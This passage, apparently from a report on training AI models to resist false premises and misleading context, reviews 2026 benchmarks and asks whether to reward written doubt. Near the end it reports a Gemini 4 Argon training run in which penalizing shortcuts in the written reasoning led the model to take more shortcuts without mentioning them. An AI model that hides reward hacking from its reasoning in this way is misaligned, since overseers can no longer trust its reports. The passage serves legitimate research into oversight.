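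| Consistency training | Multiple-choice questions | Yes | No |
| Confidence rewards | Quizzes and mathematics | No | No |
| Seeking counterevidence | Two discovery games | No | Yes |
| Investigators' reasoning | Avalon | Yes | Yes |

Doing well on direct questions may not carry over to ordinary work. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models that could correct a false premise when asked about it directly. They often failed to correct the same premise when it was part of a routine task, even though an analysis of the open models suggested that those models still detected the error. A model trained on quizzes might likewise reject the clerk's claim when asked whether it is true, but repeat it when asked to prepare a payment report.

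Recent models vary greatly in how well they resist false claims. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student submits correct engineering work but insists that it is wrong. On problems the models could solve themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 25.5%. Three open-weight models rejected between 20% and 50%.

Gemini 4 Argon's result shows that a current model can be very resistant to this kind of pressure. But the test compares finished models, so it doesn't show which part of their training caused the difference. It also uses only correct work, so a model that approved everything would score perfectly.

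More capable models don't necessarily resist every kind of misleading context. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the answer that matched reality in only 13.6% of cases. Among Qwen3 base models, larger ones were generally more susceptible. The main cause in those models was misleading worked examples in the prompt, which differ from an explanation like the clerk's. A ledger full of payments that earlier reviewers wrongly approved might have a similar effect.

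### Rewarding written doubt

The easiest training signal may be the text of the model's reasoning. A developer could reward phrases such as "I have not seen the amendment" and penalize ones such as "the note explains the timing". The model might then learn to write the rewarded phrases and still clear the payments.

The training run described earlier, reported in Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), gives a reason for concern. Developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share taken without mention more than tripled. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training worked much better than it did.

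The claim that rewarding doubt would have the same effect is an inference, because Google's run penalized an unwanted behavior and did not involve justifications. The Avalon model offers some support, since its first set of rewards was for completed explanations and it became no better at naming exactly the right pair.

Developers could instead reward the model's verdicts on matched files without scoring its reasoning. Each file would contain the clerk's note, but only some would contain a genuine amendment. To earn the full reward, the model would have to clear the payments when the amendment was there and leave them open when it was missing.
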